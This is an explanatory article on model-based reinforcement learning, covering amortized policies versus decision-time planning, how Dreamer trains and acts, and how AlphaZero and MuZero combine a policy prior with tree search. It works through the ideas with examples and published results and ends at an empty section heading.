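# Learned policies in model-based agents: acting without consulting the world model

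## What does it mean for an agent to act without consulting its world model?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to score better. Some agents also learn a world model, a component that predicts what will follow from an action. Some of these agents try out their options in the model before each move, as a chess player does mentally. Many others use the model mostly in training, where it helps to train a separate network that maps the current situation straight to an action. When one of these agents acts, that network chooses the action without simulating the future.

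### The basic terms

A robot vacuum cleaner returning to its charging dock can illustrate the basic terms. The robot's *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, including where it is in the flat, how much charge it has left, and whether the hall door is open. Its *actions* might be moving one step forward, back, left or right. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number its designers chose to reflect what they want, such as 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for anything else.

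Training aims at more than the next reward. Its target is the *return*, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a dock 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now and a dock 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so a well-trained robot takes the shorter way round the sofa.

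A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives a probability for each action a in each state s. A *value function* estimates the return that the agent can expect from a state if it keeps following its policy; a network that does this estimating often goes by the name of critic. Neither of them predicts where the robot will be or what its camera will show. That is the work of the *world model*, which Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write as

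p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t).

The world model takes the current state and an action as input and gives probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward. The policy outputs the action.

The robot seldom observes its full state. Its camera may show a white door in a flat that has three, and the robot can tell which one it is only from what it has already seen and done. The agent therefore keeps a *latent state*, a list of numbers that summarises what this history reveals about its situation. In many agents, the world model computes this summary.

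### Planning at the moment of choice, and planning beforehand

The robot could use its world model to choose each step, which is called *decision-time planning*. The model predicts the outcome of each of the four actions, then the outcomes of the actions that could follow, and so on to a fixed depth. Each chain of simulated states and actions is a *rollout*. For each rollout, the robot adds up the predicted rewards and the value function's estimate for the final state. It takes the first action of the rollout with the highest total, then discards the rollouts and plans again.

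Searching every action sequence takes a lot of computation. With four actions and a horizon of five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences to score. Even if the agent computes shared beginnings only once, it needs 1,364 one-step predictions to choose a single move for the robot. At ten steps, there are more than a million sequences. These figures assume that each action has one certain outcome. If every move could end in three different ways, exhaustive search to depth five would cover 12⁵, or about 249,000, branches. Practical planners therefore sample or prune, and Murphy describes a family of methods that do this. A policy network needs only one pass to choose a move, however far away the dock is.

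*Background planning* uses the same world model at another time. Murphy's example is Dyna, a design from 1990. The agent takes a real step, records it and updates its model. The model then generates simulated steps from places the agent has already visited, and the agent learns from these much as it does from real experience. Our robot could do this while it charges. When it next reaches the kitchen door, it has already done the planning relevant to that door, which has slightly changed the policy's weights. Dreamer, which learns its behaviour from imagined rollouts, is the best-known recent agent of this type, while MuZero plans both in training and in play.

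Decision-time and background planners differ in when they use the model. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a decision-time planner as using the model to improve its behaviour while it interacts with the environment, and a background planner as using the model to improve itself while it is not interacting.

Neither decision-time nor background planning is always better. A decision-time planner can take on a new reward function without retraining, as Murphy points out, but it is much slower. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) write in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* that background planning gets more out of limited real experience. However, the resulting policy is brittle in situations unlike its training. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based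 Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two in tasks that demand fast responses. Background planning did better when both were in their classical forms, but modern decision-time planning matched or beat modern background planning, both when the agent had to learn and plan together and when it had to transfer to a changed task.

### Amortization

To amortize a cost is to spread it out, and researchers use the word for computation done in training that reduces the computation needed for later decisions. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the general form as a family of similar problems, each with its own context x, where the goal is to find the answer y that minimises an objective f(y; x). For the robot, x is the state, y is the action, and f is the negative expected return. A solver could work through every problem from scratch, whereas an amortized method trains a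 network on many contexts to predict the answer directly. The network learns either by copying answers a solver has already found or by adjusting its own answers to lower f.

Amos calls a network "fully amortized" if it has no access to f after training. A "semi-amortized" network keeps that access and uses it to refine its first guess, usually over several steps. Amortization can save a lot of time. In one of Amos's examples, a network trained on images of handwritten digits solves a batch of 1,024 small optimization problems in about 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes about 8 seconds.

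Chess provides a measured example for planning itself. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches many moves ahead, to estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds each, the 15.3 billion estimates would take a single machine about 8,864 days. The researchers then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict those estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move in the current position and the program picks the one with the highest score, without searching through the continuations.

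The resulting network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization cannot explain this, because the network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occurred in its training data. But it remained weaker than Stockfish, the program it was trained to imitate. At the same 50 milliseconds a move, Stockfish solved 99.8% of the puzzles, and in a tournament among programs it rated 2711 to the network's 2299. This fits a more general observation in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) that amortized estimates are usually worse than estimates computed separately for each case, since one set of weights has to serve every case.

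The researcher Beren Millidge draws a similar distinction between *direct* and *amortized* optimization. A direct optimizer computes an answer for each situation as it arises, and more computing time allows a deeper search and usually a better answer. An amortized optimizer did its optimizing during training. In a new situation it relies on what the network learned from its training examples, so the quality of its answer depends on how well the network generalizes. Millidge expects the two to differ in safety as well as speed.

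*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) drew an earlier, academic version of the distinction, classifying algorithms by two separate criteria. The first is whether an algorithm works out its answer afresh for each state or gets it from a trained function. The second is whether that answer is a whole sequence of actions or a rule for choosing one action at a time. Ordinary planners work out action sequences afresh, while some methods from control theory work out a fresh rule for each state. Standard model-free reinforcement learning, which has no world model at all, trains a function that yields one action at a time. Trained functions that produce whole action sequences were nearly absent from the literature in 2020, and the paper compares them to the fixed action patterns of animals.

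*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* argues that the distinction between amortized and direct methods lines up rather well, though not perfectly, with the distinction between model-free and model-based ones. An agent that trains an amortized policy inside a learned world model is an exception. It is model-based because it learns from the model, but amortized because it acts from the trained policy. So you can't tell from the label "model-based" whether an agent consults its model when it chooses an action. Some agents mix the two methods, using a trained policy to propose actions and a search to examine them.

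### Three degrees of use

A world model can influence an agent's choice in more than one way, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing them.

The weakest use of a world model is to supply the latent state. The policy takes a summary that the world model has computed and returns an action. This may still involve prediction. In Murphy's account, an agent updates its internal state in two stages. It forecasts the next state from the last state and the last action, then corrects that forecast using the new observation. Such an agent runs part of its world model at every step, but the forecast concerns an action it has already taken. The robot keeps track of which white door it is facing without comparing what would happen if it turned left or right.

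A stronger use is to roll the model forward before acting, so that the agent predicts the consequences of actions it has not yet taken. In the strongest use, the agent's action depends on those predictions, so it would have acted differently if the rollout had come out differently. A log of the computation is enough to show that a rollout took place, but showing that it affected the action requires changing the rollout while holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the action changes.

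These last two can separate in practice. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models the option of simulating an action before taking it, in tasks such as navigation and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The simulator in these tasks was a copy of the environment, so bad predictions cannot explain the results. GPT-5 called it in about 21% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick called it in more than 99%, and its average success rate was 0.27 with the simulator available and 0.35 without. The researchers report that agents often discounted what the simulator showed and grew more confident in a mistaken first belief.

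The study tested language models with an external simulator rather than agents that had learned a world model. The newest of these language models dates from 2025, so the rates may well have changed. A lower success rate also does not prove that the agent ignored the rollouts, since a rollout can lead to a worse choice, and some of the agents fell into loops of replanning. Still, the study gives reason not to infer that simulation governs what an agent does just because the agent has a simulator, or even because it has used one.

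An agent acts *without consulting its world model* when it chooses an action without first making any rollouts. It may still depend on the model for its latent state. Even looking one step ahead counts as consulting the model. For example, Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version of their chess network that scores positions instead of moves. To use it, the program must first work out the position that each legal move would produce. The rules of chess are a perfect world model of chess, so this version consults a world model to a depth of one move, while the version that scores moves directly does not.

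An agent that acts without consulting its world model may still plan in some sense. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that decision-time planning in reinforcement learning usually means interacting with an explicit world model, but the paper uses a looser definition that doesn't require this. Under that definition, a policy network could plan by evaluating future actions within its own layers, without using the agent's world model.

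All this bears on what a person can find out by looking inside. Suppose that an engineer can decode the vacuum cleaner's world model completely. The model predicts, correctly, that a step to the left leads towards the dock and a step forward leads under the sofa. Both predictions hold whichever way the robot goes. The probability of a whole course of events makes the gap plain:

p(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · …

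Forecasting the robot's route requires both the world model, which predicts where each action would lead, and the policy, which determines which action the robot takes. An engineer who can read only the world model can see the predicted result of each action but can't forecast the route. If the robot planned by rollouts, the engineer could inspect the ones it compared before a given step and see which predicted outcome it selected. A robot with an amortized policy leaves no such record. The model's predictions shaped the policy during training, perhaps when the model was less accurate, and their influence is now stored in the weights of the policy, a separate network.

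## How does Dreamer learn by imagining, and what runs when it acts?

Dreamer is a family of agents that train a policy on rollouts from a learned world model and then act with that policy alone. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, for simulated robots that receive camera images. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third, DreamerV3, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. With one fixed configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to robot locomotion. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

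Each version of Dreamer has a world model, a critic and a policy network, called the actor. The details below are for DreamerV3 unless otherwise noted.

### The world model

Dreamer's world model is a *recurrent state-space model*, which splits the latent state into two parts. The first, h, is a deterministic memory, so the same inputs always give the same value. The second, z, is a stochastic code, which the model draws at random from a probability distribution. At each time step three networks compute

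h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

The sequence model f updates the memory h from the previous latent state and the previous action. The encoder q combines h with the new observation x_t to produce the code z. The dynamics predictor p predicts z from h alone. Three other networks take both h and z as input. One predicts the reward, another predicts whether the episode continues, and the decoder reconstructs the observation as an image.

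Suppose the vacuum cleaner has just left the kitchen and its camera shows a white door. Its memory already reflects the kitchen and the command to move forward, so the encoder can produce a code that fits the hall door and not the other two. The random draw lets the model represent an uncertain future, such as a door that is open on some days. The memory carries information across many steps without adding that randomness. In DreamerV3, the code is a set of categorical variables, each taking one of several discrete values. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV2 switched from Gaussian to categorical variables to improve performance on Atari games.

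The model learns from a replay buffer, a store of past observations, actions and rewards. Its training loss has three parts:

- The *prediction loss* penalises errors in the reconstructed observation, the reward and the continuation flag.
- The *dynamics loss* moves the forecast p towards the code distribution q that the encoder computed after receiving the observation.
- The *representation loss*, with a tenth of the weight, moves q towards p, so that the encoder favours codes the model can forecast.

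The last two losses measure the gap between p and q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and DreamerV3 ignores any gap smaller than 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Otherwise, the model could make its codes trivially easy to predict by leaving out most of the observation. Once p is a good substitute for q, the model can run forward without observations.

### Learning from imagined rollouts

The actor's training starts from latent states that the encoder has computed from replayed experience. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) describes the procedure for Dreamer-type agents. A batch of B sequences, each T steps long, gives B × T starting states, and the model rolls forward 15 steps from each one. At every imagined step, the actor samples an action, the sequence model updates h, and the dynamics predictor supplies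 z, which the encoder would otherwise compute from a camera image. The other predictors supply a reward and a continuation flag. The decoder isn't used, because the rollout stays in latent states.

The robot on its dock can therefore start from yesterday's kitchen doorway and imagine taking a left turn that it did not take then. During this training, only the actor and critic change, and the world model stays fixed. If the world model changed too, training could raise the imagined return by making the model's predictions more favorable instead of improving the actions. Any errors in the model still carry over to the actor, which learns from its predictions.

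Rollouts this short would miss most later rewards, so Dreamer adds the critic's estimates to them. The *λ-return* does this at every step of the rollout. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, give its standard form, which in the notation used here is

V_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ) v(s_{t+1}) + λ V_{t+1}]

At the last imagined state, V_H is the critic's value v(s_H). The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to the critic. DreamerV3 also multiplies the bracketed term by the continuation flag, so that nothing after the end of an episode counts.

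For a worked example, let the vacuum cleaner earn 0.1 for each step on which it picks up dirt, in addition to its reward for docking. In a three-step rollout it picks up dirt on the first and third steps, so the rewards are r₀ = 0.1, r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 0.1. The critic gives v(s₁) = 0.6, v(s₂) = 0.7 and v(s₃) = 0.9, since each step brings the robot nearer the dock. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the calculation runs backwards from the end:

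V₃ = 0.9

V₂ = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.91

V₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.91) ≈ 0.725

V₀ = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.725) ≈ 0.696

With λ = 0, the answer would be 0.64, based on one imagined reward and the critic's value for the next state. With λ = 1, it would be about 0.837, based on all three rewards and the critic's value for the final state only. A low λ makes the answer depend more on the critic, which may be wrong, while a high λ lets chance and model error accumulate over the rollout.

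The λ-returns are the critic's training targets. If the critic had rated the starting state at 0.6, this rollout would push that estimate up towards 0.696. DreamerV3's critic predicts a distribution of returns rather than a single number. It learns from replayed real rewards as well as imagined ones, while the actor learns only from imagined rollouts.

The critic matters more than the example suggests. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of γ = 0.997 and a horizon of 16 steps, and 0.997¹⁶ is about 0.95. If rewards arrived at an even rate, about 95% of the discounted total would fall beyond the end of the rollout, where the critic estimates it. Even someone who watched every training rollout would therefore see only a short stretch of the future that the actor is learning to bring about.

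### How the actor's gradient changed

In the first Dreamer, the actor is trained to maximise the expected sum of the λ-returns along the rollout. The return depends on predicted rewards and values, which depend on imagined states, which depend on the actions and so on the actor's weights. Neural networks compute each of these steps, so the algorithm can differentiate through all of them. It computes how a slightly sharper turn of the wheels would change each later state and the final return, and adjusts the actor accordingly. To make the random choice of action differentiable, Hafner and colleagues write it as a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s)ε), where the actor outputs μ and σ, and the noise ε is sampled independently of the actor.

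DreamerV3 uses REINFORCE instead, an older method that needs no derivatives of the world model. *R2-Dreamer* (2026), which leaves this part of DreamerV3 unchanged, gives a loss that amounts to

L = −E Σ_t [ (V_t − v(s_t)) / max(1, S) · log π(a_t | s_t) + η H(π(· | s_t)) ]

Training minimises L while treating the fraction as a constant. The difference V_t − v(s_t), called the *advantage*, measures how much better the rollout went than the critic estimated. In the example it is 0.696 − 0.6 = 0.096, so the update makes the robot's first action more probable in that state. A negative advantage would make it less probable. S is the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, and dividing by it keeps large rewards from outweighing the rest of the loss. H is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy term has a small weight, η = 0.0003,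 and rewards the actor for continuing to try alternatives.

In the first Dreamer, the model supplies slopes that show which direction to change the actor's action, while in DreamerV3 it supplies only samples of what happened after an action.

### One real time step

When DreamerV3 acts, it does the following:

1. The sequence model updates h from the previous latent state and the action just taken.
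2. The encoder combines h with the new observation to produce z.
3. The actor takes h and z, and the agent samples an action from the probabilities that it returns.

The cycle then starts again with the next observation. Hafner and colleagues state that the agent selects its actions "without lookahead planning". Most of the machinery that trained the actor is idle at this point:

| Part | Training the world model | Imagined rollouts | Acting |
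|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model (h) | runs | runs | runs |
| Encoder (z from the observation) | runs | supplies starting states | runs |
| Dynamics predictor (z without the observation) | runs | runs | idle |
| Reward and continuation predictors | run | run | idle |
| Decoder | runs | idle | idle |
| Critic | idle | runs | idle |
| Actor | idle | runs | runs |

If an engineer deleted every component marked idle in the last column from a trained Dreamer robot, the robot would choose its actions exactly as before. Deleting the sequence model or the encoder, however, would leave the actor without its usual input. When it acts, Dreamer therefore depends on its world model only for its latent state, which is the weakest of the three kinds of dependence set out earlier. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses q for inference from an observation and p for the model's own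 predictions. In this notation, Dreamer needs q to act but never samples from p.

The parts of Dreamer that don't run when it acts include the reward predictor, which scores outcomes, and the critic, which scores situations. These two hold most of the information about the agent's goal, but they don't influence the actor once it is trained, so changing the reward doesn't change the agent's behavior until training resumes.

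### PlaNet, which searched at every step

Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, has a similar world model but uses it to plan each action. As *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) explains, PlaNet has no policy or value network. It searches for actions with the *cross-entropy method*, which starts by sampling many random action sequences. The world model predicts the total reward for each sequence. The planner keeps the best sequences, samples new ones resembling them, and repeats.

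*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports that its implementation of PlaNet, with 1,000 candidate sequences, 10 rounds and a horizon of 12 steps, evaluates the world model 120,000 times before each action. Dreamer makes no such evaluations when it acts.

Dreamer uses less compute than PlaNet to act, and it also scored higher. On 20 visual control tasks, Hafner and colleagues report an average score of 823 for the first Dreamer after 5 million environment steps, against 332 for PlaNet. D4PG, a leading model-free agent, scored 786 after 100 million steps. The comparison with PlaNet does not isolate the effect of moving planning into training, because Dreamer also added a critic, which is a learned value function. PlaNet counts only the rewards within its short horizon, and the same paper shows that learning a value function makes Dreamer much less sensitive to the length of its rollouts.

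### Dreamer 4

Murphy classes all four generations of Dreamer as background planners. The newest, Dreamer 4, replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) built it with 2 billion parameters and trained it in three phases. First, the world model learns to predict video, some of it paired with actions. Next, the researchers add small output networks, or heads, for the policy and the reward, and train the policy head to copy human players. Finally, they improve the policy head by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, while keeping the transformer frozen.

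This last phase uses only the sign of the advantage. It makes actions that did better than the critic's estimate more probable and the others less probable, regardless of the size of the difference. A further term keeps the policy close to the earlier one that imitated humans.

Dreamer 4 learned from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of human Minecraft play, without interacting with the game during training. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The best rival, a vision-language model trained to copy the same players, made the pickaxe in 11% and found no diamonds. An average human player with Minecraft experience needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to reach a diamond. During the test, a fixed sequence of task prompts guided the agent through the intermediate goals, so the policy did not supply all of the long-range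 structure.

Dreamer 4 separates the policy from the world model less clearly. Its policy head is small and takes its input from the world model's transformer, so most of the network that predicts video also runs when the agent acts. But the agent still chooses actions with the policy head, without generating future video. The parts of the transformer that handle the task can read everything else, but the parts that predict the future cannot read them. Hafner and colleagues did this so that only actions, and not the current task, can directly influence the predictions. For a given action, the forecast is therefore the same whether the agent's task is to mine iron or to chop wood.

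### What planning adds to a trained Dreamer

In 2026 Spieler and Behnke put decision-time planning back into the first Dreamer. Their planner, Dream-MPC, rolls the policy forward 15 steps in the world model and adds noise to the actions to make five candidate sequences. It improves each candidate with one gradient step that increases the predicted λ-return, and the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. The planner therefore uses the reward predictor and critic to choose every action, whereas an ordinary Dreamer doesn't use them when it acts.

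The researchers compared this agent with several others on four simulated control tasks, using three training runs for each. The scores are mean returns with standard deviations:

| Agent | Acrobot Swingup | Cheetah Run | Hopper Hop | Walker Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 7 ± 18 | 535 ± 70 | 1 ± 4 | 228 ± 149 |
| Dreamer, no planning | 134 ± 91 | 751 ± 111 | 182 ± 43 | 575 ± 33 |
| Policy with one-step gradient planning | 144 ± 7 | 591 ± 131 | 158 ± 47 | 556 ± 33 |
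| Policy with cross-entropy search | 12 ± 26 | 674 ± 20 | 43 ± 42 | 638 ± 21 |
| Dream-MPC | 147 ± 101 | 836 ± 49 | 298 ± 86 | 632 ± 52 |

Dream-MPC raised the mean score by about 64% on Hopper Hop and by roughly 10% on the other tasks, although on Acrobot the difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. The two other ways of combining a policy with planning often did worse than Dreamer without planning.

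Dream-MPC also planned during training, so it collected and learned from different experience than the ordinary Dreamer. The table therefore cannot separate the benefit of better choices in the moment from the benefit of better training. Spieler and Behnke ran a cleaner test on another agent, BMPC, whose policy learns by imitating a planner. They took finished agents and switched on their planner only for evaluation. The average score rose from 706 to 725 on the DeepMind Control Suite and from 428 to 874 on a set of simulated humanoid tasks, though one reaching task accounts for more than half of the latter gain. On robot-arm tasks, the success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.79.

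The planner took about 45 milliseconds per decision on a single graphics card, while PlaNet took 31, even though the planner needs only 75 model evaluations per step and PlaNet needs 120,000. The planner is slower partly because computing gradients through the recurrent model takes a long time.

*Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* makes a broader claim for decision-time planning.

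This 2026 paper observes that Dreamer "deploys a static actor", whereas TD-MPC2, an agent from a rival family, predicts about 9,200 latent states before every action. It treats the success of that family as evidence that a world model can be more useful at decision time than in training alone. Spieler and Behnke's figures support this only in part. On eight control tasks, DreamerV3 averaged 239 and TD-MPC2 averaged 657. With its planner switched off, TD-MPC2 still averaged 367, so something other than planning at decision time accounts for part of the gap.

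A lighter use of the model is to interrupt the policy only when the model has little experience of the current situation. Wen and colleagues modified Dreamer-style world models so that the network that forecasts the next state also measures how little experience supports the forecast, which they call doubt. In one maze test, they repainted a dead end after training and ran the same agent twice from the same random seed. In the first run, the agent acted as usual, circled inside the dead end, and reached its goal at step 362. In the second, a rule turned the agent around once doubt had stayed high for three frames, and it reached the goal at step 190. A single pair of runs illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish an average gain.

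Burchi and colleagues leave the acting loop unchanged but continue training during the test. At the start of each episode, their method copies the trained weights. At every step, it updates the copied world model on a mix of old experience and the agent's latest observations, then improves the actor on fresh imagined rollouts. They tested it in Memory Maze, where an agent must find coloured objects in a maze it sees only in part. On the largest maze, a Dreamer variant called R2I improved from 42.0 to 54.1, compared with 67.7 for a human player. DreamerV3 improved from 22.1 to 32.5 on the second-largest maze but only from 6.0 to 7.9 on the largest.

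The gain came from learning about the particular maze. In a simpler two-dimensional version, DreamerV3's score rose from 46.2 to 185.0 with the full method, but only to 47.0 when the same amount of extra training used only old data. On ordinary control tasks and Atari games, where the agent can see most of what it needs, scores rose by less than 2%.

This method falls between background and decision-time planning. The actor still picks each action in one pass, and the rollouts start from sampled past states, so the agent does not compare possible futures from its current state. But rollouts from moments earlier in the same episode have changed the weights that produce the action.

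## How much of AlphaZero's and MuZero's choice is made by the policy prior, and how much by search?

AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing agents from DeepMind, have a policy network, as Dreamer does, but they use it to guide a search through possible futures before each move and choose the move from the search results, rather than acting on the network's output directly. The network is called the *policy prior* because it supplies move probabilities before the search has examined anything. Researchers can measure what the prior and the search each contribute by switching the search off and choosing moves from the prior alone. Search makes a trained agent far stronger at Go and chess, but adds much less in many video games and control tasks.

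### One simulation

The search method comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described the method. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* extended the approach to other board games under the name AlphaZero. A single network takes in the position and returns a prior, which is a probability for each move, and a value. The value estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

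*Monte Carlo tree search* uses this network to build a tree of positions connected by moves. For each move in the tree, the program stores its prior probability P, the number of visits N and the average value Q of the positions it has led to. The program then runs hundreds of simulations, each with three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program takes the move with the highest selection score, works out the position that follows, and repeats this until it reaches a position that is new to the tree.
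2. The network evaluates the new position once. Its move probabilities become the priors for the moves available there.
3. The program goes back along the path, adds one visit to each move, and updates each average with the new value, counted from the side of the player who made the move.

The selection score for a move a in a position s is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

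The Q term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior. It shrinks each time the program visits the move and grows slowly while the program visits others. The number c sets the balance between the two terms. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives MuZero's c as 1.25 plus a term that grows so slowly that c is only 1.27 after 400 visits.

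After the simulations, the program plays each move with a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is a setting called the temperature. For the strongest play, τ is close to zero, and the program takes the most visited move. One lucky evaluation can give a move a high average value, but the move will not get many visits unless later evaluations keep that average high.

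Step 1 requires a world model to compute the position that follows each move. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game, whereas MuZero uses a learned model. Both therefore consult a world model before every action.

### A worked example

Suppose a chess program has only two moves, a quiet move with a prior of 0.9 and a sacrifice with a prior of 0.1. The quiet move's true value is 0.4 and the sacrifice's is 0.6. Let c be 1.25, let an unvisited move count as 0, and assume that every visit returns the move's true value. Before the first simulation both scores are zero, so the program starts with the quiet move, which has the higher prior.

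The quiet move then wins every comparison until it has 25 visits. At that point the scores are

quiet move: 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.9 × √25 / 26 ≈ 0.616

sacrifice: 0 + 1.25 × 0.1 × √25 / 1 = 0.625

The 26th simulation therefore tries the sacrifice for the first time. Once the program has found that it is worth 0.6, its score jumps to 0.919, and the next 11 simulations go to the sacrifice as well. After that, the visits alternate unevenly between the two:

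| Simulations so far | Visits to the quiet move | Visits to the sacrifice | Move the program would play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 | quiet move |
| 50 | 32 | 18 | quiet move |
| 97 | 48 | 49 | sacrifice |
| 400 | 107 | 293 | sacrifice |

A search of 25 simulations never examines the better move, the sacrifice. A search of 50, which is MuZero's budget in Atari games, finds that the sacrifice has a higher value but still plays the quiet move because it has more visits. The sacrifice overtakes the quiet move in visits only at the 97th simulation.

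With priors of 0.99 and 0.01, the program would not try the sacrifice until the 1,215th simulation. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games, so its search would end without trying the sacrifice, which is the better move. But the prior has this much influence only while the move it favours has a high estimated value. If the quiet move were worth −0.4, with the original priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the program would try the sacrifice on the third simulation, because the untried sacrifice would be valued at 0.

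A short calculation shows how the balance shifts in a longer search. Each visit lowers the bonus of the move that received it, so the scores of the moves under consideration stay nearly level. If α is that common level and n is the total number of visits, rearranging the selection score gives each move's share of the visits:

N(a) / n ≈ (c / √n) · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

The weight of the prior falls inversely with the square root of the number of simulations, so going from 50 simulations to 800, sixteen times as many, cuts it to a quarter. He et al. cite earlier work showing that the visit shares track the solution of an optimization problem that rewards high value and penalizes departures from the prior. The final choice is therefore a compromise between high value and staying close to the prior, and the prior's share of it is only meaningful for a given number of simulations.

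The tree is also an incomplete record of the agent's options. A move with a very low prior probability may have no value in the tree, and nothing there explains why it was left out.

### How the prior learns to copy the search

The prior starts out random and improves by imitating the searches it guides. AlphaGo Zero plays games against itself and runs a search at every move. It saves each position together with the visit shares π from that search and, once the game is over, the winner z. Training then adjusts the network to minimise

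l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part moves the value v towards the actual result. The second moves the network's probabilities p towards the visit shares.

In the chess example, 400 simulations give visit shares of 0.27 for the quiet move and 0.73 for the sacrifice. Training pushes the prior from 0.9 and 0.1 towards those shares. If the prior matched them, the second part of the loss would fall from 1.71 to 0.58, and the network would give the sacrifice the higher probability without any search. The next search from this position would try the sacrifice first, and could use the simulations it saved to look for a better move.

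Hamrick and colleagues note that this alternation between search and imitation is also known as *expert iteration*. The search acts as the expert, and the network learns to produce the search's answer in one pass. The prior is therefore an amortized policy, but the planner it learns from also depends on it.

Because of this circularity, if the prior gave a good move almost no probability, the search would never visit the move and training would not correct the prior. AlphaGo Zero reduces this risk by adding random noise to the priors at the root of the tree during self-play, with the noise making up a quarter of the resulting probabilities. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program also samples its move in proportion to the visits instead of always taking the most visited one, which adds variety to the positions it learns from.

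In a first run of about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations, or about 0.4 seconds, per move. A newly trained network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far.

### MuZero's learned model

MuZero plays without being told the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built it from three functions in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third computes the policy prior and the value from any hidden state. The search then proceeds as in AlphaZero, with the dynamics function in place of the rules.

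To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of real experience and runs the dynamics function for five steps, using the actions it took. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the return that followed, and the prior with the share of visits the search gave each action at that point. The hidden state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

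A model is *value-equivalent* for a set of policies if it predicts the values those policies have in the real environment. It can omit everything else. A value-equivalent model for the robot vacuum cleaner must predict that a left turn brings the reward for docking sooner, but it can leave out the colour of the walls. Dreamer's world model, in contrast, has to retain enough information to reconstruct the camera image. MuZero is trained towards value equivalence, but the training does not guarantee it.

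MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its Go searches took about 0.1 seconds in training, but with up to ten seconds of thinking time, MuZero still played as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the true rules.

Planning helped much less in Atari games. Scores rose slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100. MuZero performed well even with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the prior's choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues take this as a sign that the prior had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. Search still mattered during training. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of possible actions, but larger budgets led to much higher scores.

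### Search in training and search in play

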